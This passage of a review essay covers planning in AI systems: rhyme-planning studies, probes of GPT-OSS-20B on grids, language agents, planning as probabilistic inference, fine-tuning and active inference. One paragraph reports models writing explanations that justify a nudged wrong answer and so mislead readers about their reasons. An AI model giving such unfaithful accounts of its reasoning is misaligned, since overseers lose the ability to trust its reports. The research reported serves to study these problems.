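| Maar and colleagues: 23 models | In all models | Strong only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | More often than chance in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen: 5 Qwen-3 models | In up to about 40% of couplets | – | No clear sign |
| Ma and Rui: 14 models | In most models | 63% in Gemma-3-27B, near zero in the others | Not tested |

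### How much the studies disagree

The studies agree more on their results than on their conclusions. Two of them tested the line break separately, and both found a strong effect in Gemma-3-27B and little or none in the Qwen-3 and Llama models. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count a state at the last word of the first line as a plan if changing it changes the rhyme. Ma and Rui describe the same result as the model responding to a word already in its input.

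The stricter description seems better. The activity at the last word is where the model represents the line as ending in, say, "brick". Changing that activity may just make the model represent the line as ending in "rain", which would change the rhyme without any plan for the second line. The same problem arose with the maze network's cheese. The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to explain this way, because some of the inserted features stood for a particular word, such as "green". Misrepresenting the first line's ending would presumably have led to other words with the same sound as well.

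The disagreement over backward planning is more substantial. Two studies reached different conclusions about Qwen-3 models, but they used different tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so that only the remaining words could point to a rhyme, and looked for any result above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, which pushed the model towards the new rhyme whatever words came before it. This could have hidden a weak influence from those words. On the other hand, a model could complete a line correctly by planning only a short phrase such as "in the night", and Hanna and Ameisen found some features in the larger models that prepare for such phrases. Both results would make sense if the rhyme influenced the last few words but little of the line before them.

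A model may also have little need to plan a rhyme, because the first line remains in the text. Like Brooks's robots, it can look again when it needs to. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training also reduces the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies it before the model has to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from its own mistakes, and might therefore learn to plan more. The strongest agents of 2026 are larger than Qwen-3 14B and have had much more training of that kind, so the weak results on couplets may not apply to them.

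### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grid navigation. They gave it the whole grid as text and told it to reach a marked square in as few steps as possible. They used 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide and from open floor to mazes, with ten runs on each. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference.

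The model wrote out some reasoning before each move. Arghal and colleagues recorded its activity just before and just after this text, and trained probes to identify what was in each square from that activity. Using the activity from before the reasoning, their better probe was right about 75% of the time. It almost always found the goal, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. A simpler probe was right less than 40% of the time, so the better one may have computed part of the answer itself rather than reading it all from the model's activity.

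The researchers used these maps to check whether the model's mistakes would have been sensible if the decoded map were accurate. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the decoded map, which fits the idea that the model was pursuing the right goal with a faulty map. But a random mistake will sometimes be a best move on a faulty map by chance, and the share fell to 37% in the densest mazes, where chance matches are probably rarer. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall. About 87% of all moves were best moves on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

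The accuracy of the probes' maps fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right about 42% of the time using activity from before the reasoning, and 66% using activity from after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activity gave better predictions, though still poor ones. The probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in only 0.1%, but a probe could easily beat that by predicting that the model would keep going in the same direction.

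Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards its immediate action. Alternatively, the written reasoning may now contain the route, so the model can look it up there. Either way, overwriting a single layer did not change the model's choices, so the probe results don't show that the model uses the decoded maps or plans to navigate.

Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of its few poor moves on these grids, 75% went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key.

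Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a tendency stored in its weights sometimes overrode the goal in its instructions.

### Goals and plans in writing

Many AI agents now work from goals written in plain language. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores goals, beliefs and plans as text. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. Each has a written backstory that includes its goals. The program records what an agent observes, picks out the important memories, and has the language model write a plan for the next day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes.

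If we treat the whole program as the agent, its written goal does well on the four-part test. The goal exists before the outcome does, and the program passes it to the model whenever it needs a plan. Somebody can mistype the goal, and we can edit it without changing the agent's recorded beliefs, as an engineer can change the coordinates in the pole robot's memory. But the goal controls the agent only to the extent that the language model acts on it.

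Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to predict than agents trained by reward alone, because people can read the goal and the plan, and the model can use common sense to apply the goal in new situations. They discuss agents that learned to open chests where keys were scarce, and then collected far too many keys where keys were plentiful. They say a language agent with the goal of opening chests would collect only the keys it needed. GPT-OSS-20B mostly behaved as they predict, ignoring the useless key in 83% of runs. It did not ignore the key in the other 17%, which suggests that stating the goal is not always enough, at least for a fairly small model that keeps no separate record of its plans.

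A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay objected that developers also train language models on long tasks, which could put goals that nobody has written down into the weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the model inside a language agent answers one prompt at a time and has no information that an agent will act on its answers. It could pursue a long-term plan only by storing the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They added that they were not defending models trained to act as agents, which they consider a different kind of system. This narrower claim avoids the objection, but it doesn't help us predict the behaviour of agents that use such models.

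Written reasoning can also follow from a decision instead of causing it. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which a prompt nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote an explanation that justified it. Maar and colleagues see this as forward and backward planning, with the answer as the target and the explanation as the words leading up to it. Such an explanation misleads readers about why the model chose the answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried about such results because they could not reproduce them with GPT-4, but Maar and colleagues cite later work that found the same problem in newer reasoning models.

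Programming agents provide more direct evidence about written plans. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software, using four models and eight variations of the plan. The standard plan helped the agents fix more problems, and periodic reminders reduced departures from it. A poor plan did more harm than having no plan, so written plans must influence these agents. But the agents did not always follow their plans. Like the overtrained mice, they had a stored policy to fall back on, and without a plan they used routines from their training, which were often incomplete.

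An agent can also succeed without following its plan, so researchers need to check its actions as well as its results. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes one way to do this. The agent first declares what kind of plan it will use, such as a fixed sequence of steps or a search, and a verifier then checks whether its actions follow that structure.

A match between an agent's written plan and its actions wouldn't show which caused the other, or whether both came from a routine in the weights. Researchers could test whether the plan guides the agent by changing one step partway through a run and leaving everything else alone. If the agent followed the new step, the plan would be guiding it, but if it carried on as before, the plan would be closer to a description of its behaviour. The test requires access only to the agent's text, so outsiders could run it even on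 frontier agents whose internal activity they can't inspect.

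## Choosing actions by probabilistic inference

An agent that plans by inference assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions probably led to that success. It reasons from effect to cause, as a doctor does when working out the likely cause of a rash. In planning, however, the effect lies in the future and the agent can bring about the cause.

The idea that inference can produce a plan is as old as AI research. In *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, Khardon and Sanner (2017) trace it to John McCarthy, who treated planning as logical deduction. If every action has one known outcome, a proof that the agent can reach its goal contains the actions that get it there. If outcomes are uncertain, planning requires probabilities instead. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated future actions as unknown quantities, gave each a starting probability, and computed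 how probable they were given that the agent reached its goal within a set number of steps. In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint (2009) argued that the methods an agent uses in perception, to infer the state of the world from its observations, can also infer its actions. In *Planning as inference*, Botvinick and Toussaint (2012) suggested that brains might plan this way. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) set out the mathematics behind several versions that researchers had developed under different names.

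### Reaching the Pole in four days

Suppose the pole robot is two miles south of the Pole, has four days left, and can move only a mile north or a mile south each day. Before assuming success, we give each direction a probability of 50%, so the 16 possible sequences of four moves are equally probable. Six of them reach the Pole in time: the four that begin with two steps north, plus north-south-north-north and south-north-north-north. Five of these six begin with a step north. So if the robot assumes it will arrive, it should infer an 83% probability that its first step is north.

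With 30 days left there would be over a billion sequences, too many to list. A backward pass avoids listing them by starting from the deadline. With one day left, a robot one mile from the Pole has a 50% chance of arriving by a random move, and a robot further away has none. With two days left, a robot's chance is the average of the chances at the two places it could move to. These chances are in the first row of the table, except that the chance is 100% if the robot reaches the Pole.

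| Days left | 1 mile away | 2 miles away | 3 miles away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

When the robot is two miles away with four days left, a step north gives it a 62.5% chance of arriving in time and a step south gives it a 12.5% chance, again a ratio of five to one. These figures understate what the robot can achieve because they assume that its later moves are random. A robot that repeats the inference every day always arrives in time, because any move that makes arrival impossible gets a probability of zero.

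### From counting routes to rewards

Arriving by a deadline is all or nothing, but most rewards come in degrees. Levine handles them with an extra variable at each step, "success", whose probability depends on the reward:

p(success | s, a) = exp(R(s, a))

A reward of 0 gives success a probability of 100%, a reward of −1 gives 37%, and a reward of −2 gives 14%. Positive rewards would give probabilities above 1, but subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward prevents this without changing how the actions compare. Taking the exponential of the reward is convenient because it turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities.

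A trajectory, τ, is a complete sequence of states and actions. Its probability before we assume success is

p(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ p(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This multiplies the probability of the first state by the probability of each action and of each change of state that follows. The starting probabilities p(a | s) can be equal for all actions, or they can express a habit. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

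p(τ | success) ∝ p(τ) exp(Σ R(sₜ, aₜ))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A trajectory is probable, given success, if it was fairly probable to begin with and earns a high total reward. If each day on the ice costs the pole robot a point and it must still arrive in time, two-day routes gain weight relative to four-day routes, and the probability of a first step north rises from 83% to 97%.

The backward pass works much as it did in the table. Let b(s, a) be the probability of success from now on if the agent takes action a in state s, and b(s) the same probability before it has chosen:

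b(s, a) = exp(R(s, a)) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s′)

b(s) = Σ p(a | s) b(s, a)

The agent starts at the last step and works back to the present. It can then read off its policy:

p(a | s, success) = p(a | s) b(s, a) / b(s)

The connection with ordinary planning appears when we take logarithms. Write Q(s, a) for log b(s, a) and V(s) for log b(s). If each action has only one possible outcome, the backward pass becomes

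Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ p(a | s) exp(Q(s, a))

An ordinary planner uses the same equation for Q but sets V to the value of the best action. Levine calls the values here "soft". Suppose going north has a Q of −3, going south has a Q of −5, and both have a starting probability of 50%. The soft value of the state is −3.57, between the best value of −3 and the average of −4, and the agent goes north 88% of the time. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the agent would almost never go south.

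### A gamble

The method needs more care when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The expected reward of the risky action is only 0.6. Plain conditioning on success, with equal starting probabilities, gives the actions these weights:

safe: e¹ = 2.72

risky: 0.3 × e² + 0.7 × e⁰ = 2.92

The agent therefore chooses the risky action 52% of the time. Winning contributes 2.22 of the risky action's total of 2.92, so an agent that takes this action and assumes success infers a 76% chance of winning, although the true chance is 30%.

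*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes this problem as optimistic inference. Conditioning on a good result makes everything that leads to it more probable, including events the agent can't control. Levine attributes the error to assuming that the agent has some influence over its luck. Larger rewards make the error worse. If we double all the payoffs, the agent takes the gamble 70% of the time.

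Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed. The agent may adjust the probabilities of its own actions to fit the assumption of success, but the probabilities of what follows must stay as they are. The backward pass then uses the average value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In the gamble, the weights become e¹ = 2.72 and e^0.6 = 1.82, so the agent now chooses the safe action 60% of the time, or 69% if we double the payoffs. The choice probabilities change because plain conditioning takes the exponential of each possible reward and then averages, while the corrected version averages the rewards first and then takes the exponential.

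Changing the success variable can also give the right ranking. Khardon and Sanner note that the probability of success can depend on a rescaled reward. If this probability rises in a straight line from 0 for no reward to 1 for a reward of 2, it is 50% after the safe action and 30% after the risky one. The agent then chooses the safe action 62.5% of the time. Botvinick and Toussaint describe methods that repeat the inference, using each result as the starting probabilities for the next round. A second round would raise the figure to 74%, and further rounds would bring it close to 100%. With the exponential version, each round would instead make the agent more likely to choose the risky action.

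Levine shows that even with the dynamics held fixed, the agent maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, rather than expected reward alone. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) gives an example with two actions. One ends the task with a reward of 1, and the other gives no reward but has a 50% chance of letting the agent choose again. An agent that maximises expected reward plus entropy takes the reward only 55% of the time, because each further choice adds entropy. Tolpin proposes inferring a whole policy at once, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward. An agent that drew its policy this way would take the reward 73% of the time.

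An algorithm that approximates the inference with simulated runs can also favour an action just because some runs were lucky. In one of Tolpin's tests, a robot started beside a swamp on slippery ground, where half its moves went astray. The algorithm often recommended the shortest way to the goal, past the swamp, when slips were drawn separately for each run. When runs that took the same action in the same place shared the same slips, it mostly recommended stepping away from the swamp first.

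### Which kind of inference is planning?

The optimism in the gamble is one of two problems. The other is that researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several calculations, as Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) point out in *What type of inference is planning?*. Marginal inference, which we have used so far, adds up the weights of all trajectories. MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single trajectory with the greatest weight. Marginal MAP finds the fixed sequence of actions with the greatest total weight, added up over all the outcomes that could follow from it.

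In the gamble, MAP compares 2.72 for the safe action with 2.22 for gambling and winning, so it selects the safe action. This is the right choice, but the basis for it is poor because it ignores the chance of losing. Marginal MAP compares 2.72 with 2.92, the total for winning and losing, so it selects the gamble.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compare these calculations by writing each as a search for a probability distribution q over trajectories that maximises

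average of log f(τ) + an entropy term

where f(τ) is a trajectory's weight. The average is the same in every case and only the entropy term differs. MAP has none, so it puts all the probability on one trajectory. Marginal inference includes the entropy of both actions and outcomes, and so spreads the probability over all three trajectories in the gamble: 48% on playing safe, 39% on gambling and winning, and 12% on gambling and losing. For planning, they prove that the correct term is

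H(s₁) + Σ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where H is entropy. It counts uncertainty about what will follow from an action, but not uncertainty about which action the agent will take, since the agent decides that. Marginal MAP's term is the same except that it subtracts a penalty for making actions depend on the state. An agent that uses it therefore can't plan to react to what happens.

The gamble ends after one choice, so the agent has nothing to react to, and planning inference and marginal MAP give the same answer. They can differ if the risky action is replaced with a panel that lights up in one of four equally probable colours. The agent then presses one of four coloured buttons and gets 2 if the colours match. An agent that looks at the light will always win. But a fixed plan such as "choose the panel, then press red" wins only a quarter of the time, and its weight is 0.25 × e² + 0.75 = 2.60, slightly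 less than the safe action's 2.72.

Planning inference also has an adjustable number, λ, that multiplies the rewards before the exponential and divides the logarithm of the result. At λ = 1, the risky action in the original gamble scores log 2.92 = 1.07 and the safe action scores 1. The risky action's score falls to 0.64 at λ = 0.1 and approaches its expected reward of 0.6 as λ approaches 0. A small λ therefore removes the optimism, but it is the entropy term that lets the agent plan its reactions.

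| Type of inference | Safe action or gamble | Safe action or panel |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Gamble (52%) | Safe (51%) |
| MAP | Safe (2.72 against 2.22) | Safe (2.72 against 1.85) |
| Marginal MAP | Gamble (2.92 against 2.72) | Safe (2.72 against 2.60) |
| Planning, λ = 1 | Gamble (2.92 against 2.72) | Panel (7.39 against 2.72) |
| Planning, λ close to 0 | Safe (1 against 0.6) | Panel (2 against 1) |

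When every action has one known outcome, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference agree, because the agent cannot misjudge how likely an outcome is and never has to react to an unexpected one. Marginal inference also leads to optimal choices in that case if success is all or nothing, as it was for the pole robot with a deadline.

Khardon and Sanner distinguish fixed plans from policies by the order of the calculation. Marginal MAP chooses all the actions first and then adds up the outcomes, whereas planning with reactions alternates between choosing an action and adding up what might follow. In their running example, a truck has to deliver a box to Paris, and loading and unloading each work 90% of the time. Suppose the truck and box start together in another city and there is time for four actions, including the drive, which always works. The best fixed plan repeats either the loading or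 the unloading, in case the first attempt fails, and succeeds 89.1% of the time. A policy that repeats whichever step has failed succeeds 97.2% of the time.

An agent that can't plan to react to events may also take extra steps to avoid needing to react. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task in which the agent had to be at a certain location at the end. It could jump there from anywhere, but the right jump depended on its current location, which was random. It could also use moves to turn down a dial until any jump would work, though this reduced the reward from 1 to 0.33. Their planning method didn't turn the dial and earned 1. A planner based on marginal MAP used five moves to turn the dial down and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. A perfect MAP planner averaged about 0.13.

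The type of inference often mattered less on more ordinary problems. In tests on six sets of problems from a planning competition, the new method roughly matched the best existing methods on the four sets with very little randomness. It clearly outperformed the marginal MAP planner on the two sets with more randomness.

### Fine-tuning as reweighting

The same mathematics applies to a common way of training language models. Developers take a pretrained model, the product of the basic training on text, and fine-tune it to write answers that earn a high reward. They often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If π₀ is the pretrained model and π the fine-tuned one, training tries to maximise

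average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical, while β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. The result follows from Levine's equations if we use the pretrained model for the starting probabilities and divide the rewards by β. We can also check it directly. The objective equals a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π*), so it is highest when π and π* are the same.

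Suppose the pretrained model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Reward | Pretrained | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% |
| Decent | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% |
| Excellent | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% |

A weaker penalty moves more probability to the excellent answer. An answer that the pretrained model would never give stays at zero probability whatever its reward. In this sense, the pretrained model is like a habit that the reward adjusts.

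This form of training avoids the gambler's optimism because its objective uses the average reward. If an answer's rating depends partly on luck, the answer's weight depends on its average rating, not its best one.

The optimum also changes the probabilities of single words. Suppose a pretrained model would continue a sentence with "a bookkeeper" 60% of the time and with "an accountant" 40% of the time, and the developers' reward is 1 for mentioning an accountant and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, the optimal model writes "an" 83% of the time, although "an" earns no reward by itself. A model at the optimum chooses each word as if it had considered every way of finishing the answer. It might do this by planning ahead, or training might have stored the right probability for each word. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the formula is a more reliable description of what training pushes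 towards than of what a particular model does.

### Asking for a high return

A return-conditioned policy is a network trained on records of past behaviour to predict which action an agent took, given the situation and the total reward the agent later received. To use it, an engineer enters a high reward and carries out the predicted action. This is plain conditioning on success, using records instead of a model, and it has the same risk.

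In a hypothetical set of records, 1,000 agents faced the gamble. Half played safe and got 1. Of the 500 who gambled, 150 won 2 and 350 got nothing. If we ask the network for a reward of 2, it will always predict the risky action, because only gamblers got 2. The prediction is accurate, but an agent that follows it will earn 0.6 on average. Asking for a reward of 1 gives a better result, because the network will predict the safe action and the agent will earn 1.

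The problem disappears when each action has a certain outcome, because an action that earned a high reward before will earn it again. When outcomes depend on chance, engineers could label each record with the average reward that followed its action in the same situation, so that lucky outcomes no longer stand out. The safe action would then be labelled 1 and the risky action 0.6, and there would be no records labelled 2 to request. This corresponds to Levine's correction, which also averages over chance outcomes before assigning any reward.

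A language model could make the same mistake without special training. If somebody asks it to continue the diary of an investor who doubled their money in a year, the most probable continuation may well include reckless trades, because many such investors have taken large risks.

### Three claims about inference

People who describe planning as inference may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. They may mean that inference algorithms can solve planning problems, that a particular agent chooses its actions by running such an algorithm, or only that the agent's behaviour fits the equations of probabilistic inference.

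A proof and a working program both show that inference can solve planning problems. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that their version of inference has the same solution as ordinary planning as λ approaches 0. Botvinick and Toussaint describe a robot that used approximate inference to find a posture for grasping a partly hidden object. The main question is which problem an algorithm solves, since plain conditioning solves the gamble for an agent that likes risk.

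Evidence that an agent computes its choices by inference has to come from inside the agent, or from predictions that rival accounts don't share. In *Goal-directed decision making as probabilistic inference*, Solway and Botvinick (2012) proposed that particular brain areas hold the parts of the model that inference would need. According to Botvinick and Toussaint, some units in a simulated network built on this proposal behaved like brain cells recorded in monkeys. For example, when the monkeys chose between two amounts of juice, some cells tracked the value of one offer regardless of the other, and so did some of the units. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* develops a similar proposal, in which groups of neurons infer a sequence of actions by exchanging messages.

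Resemblance to brain recordings can't establish that the brain chooses actions by probabilistic inference, because other mechanisms produce the same resemblance. Friedrich and Lengyel (2016), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons*, simulated a network that calculates the values an ordinary planner would use. The connections between its neurons encode which states follow from which actions, and neurons for competing actions inhibit one another until the activity settles on the value of the best one. This network also reproduced decision times and recordings from the frontal cortex. Botvinick and Toussaint acknowledged in 2012 that most work on planning as inference was theoretical, and that the idea needed predictions that would distinguish it from other accounts.

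In the gamble, for example, an agent that uses plain conditioning should become more confident of winning when the prize grows. If we raise the prize from 2 to 3, its inferred chance of winning after the risky action should rise from 76% to 90%, although the actual odds stay the same. Experimenters could test for this by offering people side bets on the result or by probing a network's expectations. Finding no such rise would count against plain conditioning but not against inference with fixed dynamics, which does not change the odds.

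A similar question is whether trained networks choose actions by inference. The Sokoban network's routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as some inference algorithms send messages forwards from the present state and backwards from the reward. To show that the network performs inference, researchers would have to find that the numbers it computes combine as probabilities do. For example, a push that leads to two equally good routes should get a higher number than a push that leads to only one.

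It is much easier to show that inference describes an agent's behaviour, because with a free choice of rewards it describes nearly everything. For any policy that gives every action some probability, we can set

R(s, a) = log [π(a | s) / p(a | s)]

and the policy will be exactly what inference recommends. Suppose the compass robot goes north 99% of the time and south 1% of the time. With equal starting probabilities, a reward of 0.68 for each step north and −3.9 for each step south reproduces its behaviour perfectly, without any mention of the Pole. A good fit is therefore informative only if the researcher specifies the rewards in advance, or if simple rewards chosen from some of the behaviour go on to predict the rest. Some theories of the brain make only a descriptive claim of this kind. Nuijten and colleagues present the theory behind active inference as one on which living systems behave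 as if they were minimising a certain planning cost.

Two language systems could give the same answers at the same rates but compute them differently. One could draft answers with the pretrained model and accept each draft with a probability of exp((r − 3) / β), where 3 is the highest reward. At β = 1, it would need about 12 drafts for each answer to the prompt with three possible answers, and would give the dull, decent and excellent answers 41%, 47% and 12% of the time. A perfectly fine-tuned network would give them at the same rates, but using probabilities stored in its weights. If the developers then decided that the excellent answer deserved no reward, the drafting system's answers would change as soon as they changed the formula, while the fine-tuned network's would stay the same until they retrained it.

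## Whether inference still needs a represented goal

The drafting system depends on an explicit reward formula. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference is an attempt to do without rewards. In this theory, an agent acts to bring about the observations it expects. This may remove the goal from the agent, or only move it to another part of the mathematics.

### Acting on expectations

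Active inference treats perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between what an agent expects and what it observes. The agent can change its beliefs to fit its observations, which is perception, or act so that its observations fit its expectations. For example, a person who expects a body temperature of 37 degrees puts on a coat when it gets cold. That expectation is a prior preference, a probability distribution that encodes the outcomes an agent seeks by giving them high probability.

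The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G, and favours those with the lowest. There are several versions of the formula. A common one is

G(plan) = KL(q(o | plan) ‖ p(o | c)) + average of H[p(o | s)]

The first term, the risk, is the KL divergence between q(o | plan), the agent's prediction of what it will observe if it follows the plan, and p(o | c), its prior preference. The risk is high when the plan will probably miss the preferred outcomes. The second term, the ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observations when the state s is known. It is high when the plan leads to states in which observations are unpredictable. The prior preference appears only in the risk.

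Suppose the pole robot takes a position reading at the end of its journey, and its prior preference gives a 90% probability to the reading "at the Pole". It can choose among four routes. The fourth always takes it to the Pole, but it arrives during a magnetic storm that makes the reading random.

| Route | Chance of reading "at the Pole" | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | 80% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
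| Often fails | 40% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always succeeds | 100% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Always succeeds, in a storm | 50% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

The robot rates an 80% chance of success slightly above certainty because 80% is a better match for the 90% it expects. Strengthening this preference to 99.9% corrects the ranking, giving the certain route a risk of 0.001 and the 80% route a risk of 0.88. The robot also rejects the storm route, although it would reach its destination, because the prior preference concerns what the robot observes, not where it is.

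Many versions of expected free energy also reward a plan for what the agent would learn from it. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) tested what information-seeking contributes in a maze where the agent doesn't know which of two places is the goal. A cue reveals the answer, but visiting it uses up a move and the agent then restarts from a random place. Finding the right goal gives a reward of 1, while a safe option that requires no information gives 0.33. Agents without an information-seeking term did not look for the cue. Other agents had the term but could not make plans in which later moves depended on where they landed, and they could not use the cue reliably. These agents had the same preferences as the agents that solved the maze, so an agent's preferences alone don't determine what it will do.

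### Where the goal goes

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that inferring states and actions from observations does not by itself produce adaptive behaviour. Something must also favour certain outcomes. The pole robot could have a perfect map and still have no reason to go north. Levine's method provides that reason through a success variable, and active inference provides it through a prior preference.

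These two devices are closely related. If p(o | c) is proportional to the exponential of a reward, a difference in log preference is a difference in reward. A preference of 90% for the Pole and 10% for anywhere else corresponds to a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) describes this exchange of rewards for log-probabilities as the foundation of active inference.

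Inference therefore seems to move the goal into the prior preference rather than remove it. An engineer could move the robot's 90% from the Pole to the weather station in Greenland, and the robot would set off south with its map unchanged. The prior preference also passes the rest of the four-part test. It is present before the robot arrives, it affects which route the robot takes, and a typing error in it would send the robot to the wrong place. In an agent built this way, the prior preference is a represented goal, even though it isn't called one.

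Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four simulated agents that differed only in this distribution. The agents had to navigate a grid, with either a strong or a mild preference for the goal, and with or without intermediate goals. Intermediate goals produced the best performance overall, but the agents that had them learned less about where their actions led. So an engineer can change the preference without editing the world model, but the change may still affect what the agent later learns.

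### When only the result remains

The argument so far applies to agents that keep a prior preference and use it to choose actions. A trained system may hold only the policy that results from combining a preference with a world model. For example, an engineer could use expected free energy to work out the robot's best move in every state, store the moves in a table and delete everything else. The robot would behave as before, but its goal would be tacit in the stored policy, and there would be no preference left to edit.

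A system can also learn a preference and a world model together. *From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns simple video games from expert play, and an agent that acts to make the model's predictions come true. The model predicts good play because it learned from experts. If nothing else in the agent favours winning, the same expectation is both its belief about how the game goes and its goal. An engineer then couldn't make the agent pursue a different result without changing what the model predicts.

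An agent's behaviour may not show whether it acts from habit or desire. Suppose an agent can press a left lever for a cherry drink or a right lever for a lemon drink. In planning as inference, the probability of each press is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its reward. An agent with a habit might start with probabilities of 80% for left and 20% for right and like both drinks equally, so it presses left 80% of the time. An agent with a desire might start at 50% for each lever but get 1.39 more reward from cherry. Since 1.39 is about ln 4, its odds of pressing left are four to one, so it also presses left 80% of the time, and watching more presses would not help us tell the two agents apart.

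If we swap the drinks and both agents know about it, the difference appears immediately:

| | Habit | Desire | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of left | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| Extra reward for cherry | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Presses left before the swap | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Presses left after the swap | 80% | 20% | 50% |

We can also use the swap to measure habit and desire separately. Before the swap, the odds of pressing left are the habit's odds multiplied by the desire's odds; after it, they are the habit's odds divided by the desire's odds. In the last column, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1. The square root of their product gives habit odds of 2:1, and the square root of their ratio gives desire odds of 2:1.

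This calculation assumes that the agent has had no time to form a new habit, and it counts as habit anything attached to the lever rather than the drink. An agent with a cached value 1.39 higher for the left lever would keep pressing left after the swap, even though a desire for cherry may have produced that value. The devaluation test has the same limitation.

Active-inference models usually have separate terms for habit and desire. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, the probability of a plan is proportional to

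exp(ln E − γG − F)

where E is the habitual probability of the plan, G is its expected free energy, and γ is the agent's confidence in its plans. F measures how badly the plan fits what the agent has observed so far, so an agent tends to continue what it is already doing. Parr (2020), in *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, uses this last term to explain why some patients with damage to the frontal lobes, when asked to clap three times, keep clapping. They can no longer predict well what each plan would lead to, so the evidence that they are clapping dominates. On this account, a person may repeat an action without either a desire for its outcome or a long-standing habit.

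### Reactive, planning and intentional agents

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, distinguish three kinds of agent. Reactive agents respond without anticipating the consequences. "Sentient" agents, a technical term that does not imply consciousness, plan by predicting what they would observe. "Intentional" or "inductive" agents also aim for a particular state of the world that may be many steps away.

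| Kind | What guides the choice | Suggested example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | A set point or a learned response | Thermostat |
| Planning ("sentient") | Predicted observations, and preferences over them | Perhaps insects |
| Intentional ("inductive") | An intended state as well | Perhaps mammals |

The paper grew out of a 2022 report that nerve cells in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong. Whenever the cells missed the ball, the experimenters gave them unpredictable stimulation or none. Friston and colleagues simulated this with an agent that had no reward and no instruction to hit the ball. It learned that misses led to random input and began to avoid them because of this ambiguity. In about two minutes of simulated play, it managed rallies of up to seven hits. On a wider, shallower board, its rallies never exceeded four hits.

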